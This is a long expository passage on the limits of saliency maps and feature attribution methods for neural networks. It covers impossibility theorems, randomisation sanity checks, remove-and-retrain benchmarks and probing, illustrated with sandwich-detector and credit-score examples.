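How much the premise about accuracy rules out depends on the test photographs. If they include loaves, plain ham and empty plates, and the network correctly labels all of these "not a sandwich", then accuracy alone rules out the "either", bread and plate detectors. The "average" detector could still fit, since a network that answers "sandwich" only for scores above 0.75 would label all these photographs correctly, as would a detector of layered textures. A more varied test set is worth having, but it has to include photographs on which the rival detectors would give different answers, and developers rarely assemble a test set with particular rivals in mind.

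The premise about heatmaps is too strong for raw gradients and occlusion values, which do reveal something about how bread and filling combine. It is also too generous in assuming that a heatmap finds the right place. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, shows that most methods in the Grad-CAM family can highlight parts of an image that the model cannot use. If the sandwich heatmap came from one of these methods, it would be weak evidence against the classifier relying on the plate.

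*Introduction to Computer Vision* makes a good case for heatmaps, arguing that the question of where a prediction comes from can be answered, and using gradient maps and Grad-CAM to expose a model that relies on a shortcut. Heatmaps can count against some detectors even if they can't single one out, so a sandwich heatmap that lit up the plate would have been a valuable warning. But they are a poor guide to how the classifier would score a lone loaf, and people seem to have the same trouble predicting the outputs of real networks. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heatmaps taught participants about some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

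"Both" and "average" reach their maximum only when bread and filling are both present, while "either" reaches it with bread alone. If many synthetic images from different starting points all contained a filling, that would count somewhat against "either". It would not count against the layered-texture detector, because a picture of bread and filling has layers.

A neuron's ideal input can also look nothing like the inputs it usually responds to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to random static, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. A search for the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all static, which makes it the single most probable image under that kind of noise, but the static that the neuron responds to never looks plain grey.

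The evidence certainly fits several detectors, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions. That alone would count equally against every experiment in science. The sandwich case is more serious because the rival detectors are simple, a network could plausibly learn any of them, and they disagree about ordinary things such as a loaf on a table. Knowledge of how networks learn could in principle show that some detectors are more likely than others. But researchers have disagreed for years about whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape, so this knowledge is probably not yet good enough to tell whether the classifier detects bread or layers.

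### Photographs that would decide

Leavitt and Morcos think researchers should keep using heatmaps and pictures of units as a source of hypotheses, but should then test those hypotheses. In their view, a strong hypothesis names its alternatives and predicts a result that could prove it wrong. To meet this standard, the hypothesis that the network detects sandwiches would have to predict the score for a loaf of bread on its own.

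Here are the predictions of six detectors for six photographs that would be easy to take:

| Photograph | Both | Either | Average | Bread | Plate | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut loaf on a table | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slice of ham on a chopping board | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty plate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sandwich on a napkin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread and ham side by side on a napkin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
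| Stack of folded towels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two columns are the same, so the six photographs would separate all six detectors. The loaf, the ham, the empty plate and the bread beside the ham would be enough on their own. The sandwich on a napkin is a useful control, because a low score there would show that something other than the food matters, perhaps the table or the lighting.

The "both" detector gives the maximum score to the bread beside the ham, which most people would not call a sandwich. A true sandwich detector would require the filling to be between the slices, which $b$ and $f$ cannot express. Its scores would match those of the layered-texture detector on every photograph in the table except the towels.

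Real scores would not be exactly 0, ½ or 1, so someone running this test would need to compare average scores across many photographs of each kind, with different breads, fillings and backgrounds. Writing down the predictions first would be sensible, since almost any pattern of scores can be made to look reasonable afterwards. A result that fits none of the columns, such as 0.3 for the loaf and 0.8 for the ham, would rule out all six detectors.

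Real photographs are better than edited ones for this purpose. Erasing the filling with software leaves traces at the edges, and an image generator asked for "bread without filling" may add a plate. Arranging and photographing the sandwiches would take an afternoon. Doing the same for hip joints would be much harder, because nobody can change the width of a patient's joint space and leave everything else alone. Researchers would have to find patients who differ mainly in that respect, or edit the scans and risk artefacts.

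Testing a network on chosen photographs can only distinguish between detectors that someone has thought of. If the network passed every test for a sandwich detector, it might still depend on the crust's brown colour, and nobody would find out until they tried a sandwich made with white bread and no crusts. Tests that change the network's hidden units can help find such cues, though someone still has to work out what the units respond to.

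## What can be proved about attributions and a model's behaviour

The three sandwich detectors were invented to have identical attributions, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, released by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim in 2022, proves that the problem is general. Suppose someone uses an attribution to infer how a model's output would change if a feature changed. If the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, and the model may be any member of a moderately rich class (neural networks easily qualify), this person is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

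### Four models with one feature

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a score that depends only on how many credit accounts they have. An applicant has five accounts, and the baseline is none. Here are four possible models, each made of straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | 0 accounts | 4 accounts | 5 accounts | 6 accounts | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
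| Falling | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offset | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness allows only one attribution, $f(5) - f(0)$. This attribution is 0.5 for the first three models, although a sixth account would raise the first model's score, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. The "offset" model behaves exactly like the "rising" one between four and six accounts, but its attribution is 0.

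None of these models is elaborate. The "falling" one is $0.15x - 0.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4)$, which a network with a single ReLU could compute.

The attribution of 0.5 is still correct. It is how much the score would drop if the applicant closed all five accounts, but the applicant probably wants to know how opening a sixth would change the score.

### The formal result

Let $\Phi_j(f, x)$ be the attribution of feature $j$ for model $f$ at input $x$, and let $X$ be a random baseline. (A single fixed baseline is a special case.) Linearity here concerns models that add up one function per feature. If $f(x) = \sum_k g_k(x_k)$, a linear method gives feature $j$ the same attribution that it would give if $g_j$ were the whole model. Together with completeness, this means

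$$\Phi_j(f, x) = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$$

This differs from the linearity condition for Shapley values, which says that attributions add up when two models are added together. Linearity would not be enough for the theorem. For example, a method for two features could give the first one $f(x_1 + 1, x_2) - f(x_1 - 1, x_2)$ and give the second whatever completeness requires. This method satisfies linearity, but its first attribution is exactly the change in the score when the first feature goes from $x_1 - 1$ to $x_1 + 1$.

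Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user has to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value. For the applicant, $H_0$ might be that a sixth account raises the score and $H_1$ that it lowers it. Let $h(a)$ be the probability that the user answers $H_1$ after seeing attributions $a$. The test has two success rates, each taken for the worst model that fits the hypothesis:

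$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in H_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f,x))$$

Specificity is 1 minus the type I error rate (answering $H_1$ when $H_0$ is true), and sensitivity is 1 minus the type II error rate (answering $H_0$ when $H_1$ is true). The theorem states that for every rule $h$,

$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers $H_1$ with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

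### Why the proof works

The proof needs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions:

1. Pick any two behaviours for the score as feature $j$ moves within $\delta$ of its current value, such as rising and falling.
2. Build one model for each behaviour as a sum of single-feature functions, using the same functions for all the other features.
3. Outside the $\delta$ range, raise or lower each model's $g_j$ until the average $\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$ gives feature $j$ the same attribution in both. Nothing within the range has to change.
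4. Both models now produce the same attributions $a$, so the user answers $H_1$ with the same probability $h(a)$ for both. The specificity is at most $1 - h(a)$ and the sensitivity at most $h(a)$, so their sum is at most 1.

Step 3 requires that the baseline sometimes falls outside the range, since the adjustment is made there, and that the model class contains the adjusted functions. Completeness fixes only the difference between the score at the input and the average score at the baseline, and a flexible model can match that difference with any local behaviour.

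### Spurious features and advice to applicants

The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. One is algorithmic recourse, or telling people how to change a decision about them. Bilodeau and colleagues formulate this as comparing the average score just above the feature's current value with the average just below it. This comparison has opposite results for the "rising" and "falling" models, but their attributions are the same, so a lender who takes 0.5 to mean "more accounts would help" may give harmful advice.

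The other use is the search for spurious features, where the test is whether the score stays constant or changes by at least $\varepsilon$ as a feature moves. The "flat" model shows that a high attribution does not prove that changing the feature near the input affects the score, and the "offset" model shows that a zero attribution does not prove that it has no effect there.

The theorem does not apply to some audits. If a feature has only two values, such as a metal token that is either on an X-ray or not, and the baseline is its absence, the change of interest is the change to the baseline. For a model that adds up its features, the attribution then equals the effect of removing the token. If the features interact, the attribution may differ from that effect. For example, bread had the same Shapley value in the "both" and "either" sandwich detectors, although covering it had different effects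 on their scores.

The theorem is also about the worst case, and networks trained on real data might rarely resemble the models in the proof. The experiments in the 2022 paper are therefore more relevant to someone with an ordinary network. When tested on trained networks for recourse and for finding spurious features, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. The methods wouldn't necessarily fail on every network, but these results suggest that the problem is not limited to the worst case.

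Simple models are an exception. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives its weight, as in the earlier salary example. The weight determines how any change to that feature affects the output. This method fails only if the feature is exactly at its average. But anyone who knows that a model is linear can usually read its weights directly.

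### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, running the model with six accounts would show whether a sixth account helps.

When the question is about an average over many possible changes, the cost depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and someone wants to know whether the average score is higher above the current value than below it. They sample $n$ inputs on each side. If the true averages differ by $\gamma$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives

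$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le e^{-n\gamma^2}$$

300 runs on each side keep the chance of error below 5% for a difference of 0.1, but the same guarantee for a difference of 0.01 takes 30,000 runs on each side.

Repeating this for each of ten features takes ten times as many runs, or 6,000 in all for a difference of 0.1. That is practical on your own computer but could be expensive through a paid service. Attribution methods also require runs, and LIME's default is 1,000 per photograph.

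Querying also has limits. If a feature affects the score only within a band covering 1% of its range, 300 random queries will all miss the band about 5% of the time. Queries can also use unrealistic inputs, as occlusion does. An applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so the lender has to run the queries or let someone else run them.

### If the model is smooth

If a model's score can't change quickly, fewer behaviours are possible near the input. In the credit example, suppose the user knows that one more or one fewer account never changes the score by more than 0.12, and that the score with no accounts is 0. With four accounts the score is then at most 0.48, so closing one of the five would lower it from 0.5. That rules out the "falling" and "flat" models. But the user still can't tell whether a sixth account would raise or lower the score, because the score could start falling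 after five. With a looser limit of 0.15, the "falling" and "flat" models are possible again.

Limits on the rate of change are useful only when they are tight. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a family of models that have such a limit but whose SHAP values still mislead about which features are relevant.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied what a user must already know about a model for an explanation to add information. They start with every model the user considers possible that gives the observed prediction, then keep those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some random sample of other inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than before. This test is easy to pass, since ruling out a single pattern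 is enough. Failing it is therefore a serious shortcoming, and even an explanation that passes may add little to what the user knows.

SHAP values computed with interventional removal at one input place no limit on the outputs of a decision tree of unlimited depth at a finite sample of other inputs, because a deep tree can change its output on tiny regions. This is true even for models that add up one such tree per feature, where each SHAP value equals the output of that feature's tree minus the tree's average output. SHAP becomes informative when the depth has a known limit, but a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and the proof relies on a sample large enough to use up all of them, so the user may learn very little in practice.

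### If the model is nearly linear

Günther and colleagues proved that if the score always stays within $\varepsilon$ of some linear function with weights $w$, gradients are uninformative, however small $\varepsilon$ is. For example, adding $0.02\sin(50x)$ never moves the score by more than 0.02, but the slope of the added term reaches 1, which would hide the slope of 0.1 in the "rising" model.

Shapley values cope much better with ripples. They average differences between scores, and the ripple changes each score by less than $\varepsilon$. With a baseline $x'$, this gives

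$$\big|\phi_j - w_j(x_j - x'_j)\big| < 2\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 in the credit example, an attribution of 0.5 over a distance of five accounts means the weight is between 0.092 and 0.108. A sixth account would then raise the score by between 0.05 and 0.15, so the advice to open one is safe.

Integrated gradients lacks this protection when there are two or more features, because it uses slopes along the path. For example, the ripple $0.02\sin(50(x_1 - x_2))$ is zero everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), yet it adds 1 to the first feature's attribution and subtracts 1 from the second's. These changes cancel in the sum, so a completeness check would not reveal the error.

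### If the change is very small

Unlike complete and linear methods, the plain gradient can show how sensitive a model's score is to very small changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test of whether this sensitivity is at most $\varepsilon/2$ or greater than $\varepsilon$. For a smooth model and a small enough $\delta$, the gradient gives the right answer. In the credit example, the gradients for the four models are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1, all of which are correct.

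How small is small enough depends on how quickly the slope changes. If the slope $g$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, a step of size $s$ changes the score by

$$g s \pm \tfrac12 \beta s^2$$

With a slope of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.05$, one more account raises the score by between 0.075 and 0.125. For four more accounts the range is 0 to 0.8, so the gradient is almost useless as advice. Günther and colleagues similarly conclude that limiting how fast the slope can change makes gradients informative, but limiting only the slope itself does not. Image classifiers built from ReLUs have no limit on how fast the slope can change, because it jumps at every threshold.

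### If the user sees many explanations

Günther and colleagues proved that, for the rich model classes they study, if a single explanation is uninformative, then any finite number of explanations is too. A model can be made to match each explanation by changing it only on an arbitrarily small region, so the explanations don't constrain its predictions on any other finite sample. The proof concerns what a user can conclude with certainty, and leaves open what a user could conclude with high probability.

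Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply to Bilodeau and colleagues that a single SHAP value is the wrong thing to test. Their example is $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features spread evenly from −1 to 1. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at $x_1 = ¼$, but its values across the whole range show that the model uses it. They argue that all the tests in Bilodeau and colleagues' 2022 paper become easy if SHAP values are known for every value of the feature, with the others held fixed.

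They are right, but the reply helps SHAP less than it seems to. By completeness, the SHAP values at each point sum to the model's score minus a constant, so adding them up only recovers the scores along that line. Computing those SHAP values also involves running the model at the same points. It would take less computation to run it there and look at the scores, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

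Many researchers average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard features with a low average. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed an example where this method discards a feature the model depends on. Their data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the model's output on the ring clearly depends on both features. But interventional SHAP also runs the model at points off the ring, and they chose the outputs there so that the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

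The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the inputs include combinations of values that never occur together in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero on every combination that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on the feature there. They also proved that a small average SHAP value means removing the feature has little effect on the predictions, and that this holds for KernelSHAP even when it approximates the true SHAP values badly. This guarantee avoids the earlier impossibility result because it concerns a feature's average effect instead of what happens near one input. It can therefore justify dropping a feature from a model, but an applicant can't use it to decide whether to open another account.

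Rankings have another problem when features carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it never ties two features. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features in a correlated pair, and a faithful ranking must then differ between them. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about at least one of the models or tie the two features.

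### Interactions as the deeper limit

Enouen and Liu think that the 2022 tests miss SHAP's main weakness by changing one feature at a time. They proved that SHAP values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if the models contain no interactions between features. Their proof uses conditional removal, under which correlated features also count as interacting. They suggest training an additive model, which sums one function per feature, on the same data and being wary of SHAP if that model can't match the original's accuracy.

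The accuracy gap between additive models and ordinary networks depended on the task. In predicting which type of tree covers a patch of forest, an additive model reached 72.4% accuracy and an ordinary network 80.4%. On photographs of 200 bird species, a ResNet-50 reached 65.0%, but a version that scored each patch separately and added up the scores reached 33.2%. Letting neighbouring patches interact in three-by-three blocks raised this to 46.8%. Most published SHAP heatmaps for images use an additive formula to explain networks like the ordinary ResNet-50.

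A large gap could also mean that the additive model was badly trained, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge. A small gap is not conclusive either, because an additive model can match a network's accuracy without computing anything similar. The bread detector and the plate detector, for example, were equally accurate on a collection where every sandwich came on a plate. It is safer to train the additive model to reproduce the network's scores, which Enouen and Liu also suggest, and to include inputs on which the two might disagree.

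## Whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned

If a heatmap explains a trained network, it should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. This is a much weaker requirement than predicting how the score responds to a change, and it is easy to test because it doesn't require knowing the correct map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Some methods produced nearly the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights.

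### Two randomisation tests

One test replaces trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues first randomised the last layer, which computes the class scores, and made a new map. They then randomised the layer before it as well, and so on down to the first layer. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained.

The other test compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a zero may carry the label "seven". The new network can only memorise its training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues trained each such network to more than 95% accuracy on those pictures, but it did no better than guessing on test pictures. If the two networks produce similar maps, those maps can't explain how pictures relate to labels.

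"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for the weight test and randomised it in 17 steps. It also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Only these small networks went through the label test.

They compared maps using four measures: the rank correlation of the pixel values, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the correlation between edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four were close to zero.

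### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced part of that result to a bug in the code, which had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed. But it also confirmed that guided backpropagation gives the same map when the last layer is randomised, even though that layer determines which class the network predicts.

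For integrated gradients, and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on whether the values kept their signs. With signed values, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible after several steps of randomisation. Multiplying by the input explains this, because the product is zero wherever an MNIST picture is black, so the digit shows up even if the gradient is pure noise. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, the maps from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT changed with the weights.

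Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation maps for the trained network were almost indistinguishable from those for a network with entirely random weights. A doctor shown either map would have had no reason to doubt it, although the bug may have exaggerated the resemblance.

### The edge detector

An edge detector uses a fixed formula, with no network, training or labels, to mark where brightness changes sharply in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that it looked strikingly like the guided backpropagation maps.

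A saliency map can look right even if it doesn't depend on what the network learned. A method that traces outlines will mark a bird's beak, eye and wing, and a viewer who already knows that the answer is "bird" will take these for the network's reasons.

Convolution itself can produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU at every position, and a score that adds up the results. Its gradient is

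$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x(i,j)} = \sum_{u,v} w(u,v)\, a(i-u,\, j-v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ run from −1 to 1, and $a$ is 1 wherever the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In an area of constant brightness, the filter's output is that brightness times the sum of its weights, so the ReLUs there are all on or all off. The gradient therefore has the same value in every flat area and differs only near edges. Even a random filter gives an edge map.

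### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

In a deep network with random weights, the gradients of the many filters mostly cancel, leaving noise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation prevents this cancellation.

Take one small patch $y$ of the photograph and a layer of random filters $w_i$, where filter $i$ affects the class score with a random weight $v_i$. The two methods give the patch these values:

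$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i:\, w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i\, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{guided: } \sum_{i:\, w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(0, v_i)\, w_i$$

Both sums include only filters that respond to the patch. Such filters resemble the patch slightly more than a random filter does, so their average points in the direction of $y$. In the gradient, $v_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the resemblance cancels out. Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms, and the rest add up to a scaled copy of the patch. The class affects only the $v_i$, about half of which are positive for any class. With enough filters, the map is therefore roughly the photograph, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

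In their experiments, a random network with 256 filters produced a recognisable image of a tabby cat. A random fully connected network produced noise, because its units would have to match the whole picture instead of a small patch, and that would take far more units.

Training only partly affects what a guided backpropagation map shows. In VGG-16, the trained convolutional layers suppress some patches of the image, such as plain background, so the map is a filtered copy of the image. But they suppress the same patches for every class. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby" (a fur hat), the plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

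### Relevance rules that lose the class

Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail for a different reason. They pass only positive contributions back through the network, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose outputs are all multiples of the same vector.

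For example, suppose each layer has two units and sends two thirds of a unit's relevance straight down and one third across. Four layers then have this combined effect:

$$\left[\frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\right]^4 = \frac1{81}\begin{pmatrix} 41 & 40 \\ 40 & 41 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance for "cat" starts at the first unit and all the relevance for "dog" starts at the second, the cat map ends up as (0.506, 0.494) and the dog map as (0.494, 0.506), a difference too small to see in a heatmap.

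On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Sixt and colleagues found this convergence in most of the modified rules they tested. With one common rule, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical. DeepLIFT was an exception because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and it converged too when they removed that feature. They suggest people overlooked the problem because most test photographs show a single object, and because it is easy to blame a strange map on the network.

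### When the right answer is the same picture

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the tests had used unsuitable tasks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence about the method.

One study used tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one task, each input was two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network was trained to name only the object from the first of two groups. For a random network, guided backpropagation highlighted both halves. For the trained network, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both correctly highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation also passed on MNIST when the task was to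 tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

These examples were judged by eye, but they refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. They don't show that it explains a class score. Training on the espresso task can change the convolutional layers so that they suppress baboons, and Nie and colleagues had already found that those layers affect the map. Maps can explain why a single trained network answered "espresso" and not "acorn" only if they differ between classes, and these experiments don't show that guided backpropagation's maps do.

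### The bias towards noise

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued that the tests' similarity measure and order of randomisation both favour the wrong methods. Several of these researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly on the tests.

Their point about the measure is simple. SSIM contains the factor

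$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so they get a nearly perfect score on the test. Plain gradients are noisy, and that alone gives them an advantage over a smoother method.

The order matters because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no classifier on top of them can use the grass, so a faithful map must leave it dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size and contributes positively to a randomly weighted sum, the weaker group outweighs it only about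 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the class scores, in which case the map shouldn't change much either.

Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the regions that each map ranked highest. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules found regions that mattered more to the prediction than those found by plain or integrated gradients. This supports those methods, although a map that merely traces the main object would also do well on photographs with one object.

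The objections weaken some results more than others. Noise can lower SSIM towards zero but can't raise it close to one, so noise doesn't explain the near-identical maps that Sixt and colleagues found. They also compared maps for two classes on an intact network, and the order of randomisation can't affect that comparison.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to pass or fail saliency methods, not to rank them. Even a pass is weak evidence, because a program that output fresh noise for every photograph would also pass. Passing is at most a necessary condition for a faithful map, and only where such a map would have to change when the weights are randomised. People still infer more from a pass than this. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascading test on maps from a new type of network, finds low similarity, and takes this as a sign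 that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity shows that the maps depend on the weights, but the highlighted regions could still be the wrong ones.

### Remove and retrain

Another test is to delete the highlighted pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. A large fall may mean that those pixels carried information, or only that the network had never seen damaged photographs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of damage alone by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

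Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test photograph and trains new networks from scratch. The lower their accuracy, the better the ranking. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels from two datasets, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101, averaged over five networks each:

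| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad (variance of the noisy gradients) | 9.23% | 15.69% |

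Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced accuracy almost not at all, and the other standard methods did worse than a random ranking. This is partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked signed values, which put pixels with large negative gradients last. Squaring the values is equivalent to ranking by absolute value, which is closer to the heatmaps people usually look at. After squaring, the three basic methods did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result.

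Unlike the randomisation tests, ROAR controls for damage to the images, but it tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. For the classifier that recognises mugs by the wooden table, a faithful map ranks the table first. If we delete the table from every photograph and retrain the network, it can learn to recognise handles instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant cues are gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels, for example by recognising a mug from the shape of the deleted region.

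The success of the last two methods in the table is also doubtful. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a network can reconstruct from their neighbours. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on another set of bird photographs. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 61.95% when the removed pixels were scattered and 5.33% when they formed a rectangle. The rectangle was chosen without using any information from a network, yet accuracy fell as low as it did for the best method in the table, though the datasets differ.

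Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. A good score may therefore reflect the shape of the deleted area more than the map's faithfulness.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

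In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that it extends far beyond saliency maps. They cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who used sparse autoencoders and found seemingly interpretable features in language models with random weights.

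Their own experiments concern probing, which means training a simple classifier to read some property from a network's activations. A probe on BERT, a language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance even when BERT's weights were random. The result isn't exactly false, because random layers pass on some information about the words they receive and a probe can pick it up, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

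They propose comparing the result for the trained network with results for $B$ randomised copies:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to score higher than every copy to pass the 5% threshold. No layer of the trained BERT did so for sentiment, and only the middle layers did for parts of speech. The test doesn't reject everything, since in a third probe, which predicted the locations of places from a small language model called Pythia, the last layers scored clearly higher than the random copies. For saliency maps, the score could be the correlation between attributions and the measured effects of changing the input, but Méloux and colleagues did not try this.

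They call beating a random network a very low bar. In their view the underlying fault is that many explanations fit the same observations, as with the sandwich detectors. Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation $e$ then minimises the expected error

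$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question about the network, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. If several explanations have the same lowest error, the data cannot decide between them, and researchers should report that uncertainty instead of picking one.

If all the questions about the sandwich classifier are about complete sandwiches or empty tables, the "both" and "either" detectors each have zero error. Adding a question about a loaf on its own gives them different errors. The framework, which Méloux and colleagues present as tentative, doesn't specify which questions to add. But it requires anyone who publishes a heatmap to state what the heatmap predicts, which most papers that use saliency maps leave the reader to work out.

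## Whether explanations help people predict and debug a model

A method that does badly on randomisation tests can still be useful if its heatmaps lead someone to a fault they would otherwise have missed. Two well-known cases, one about horses and one about chest X-rays, suggest this happens. Controlled experiments, in which researchers planted faults or asked people to predict a model's answers, have mostly found smaller benefits.

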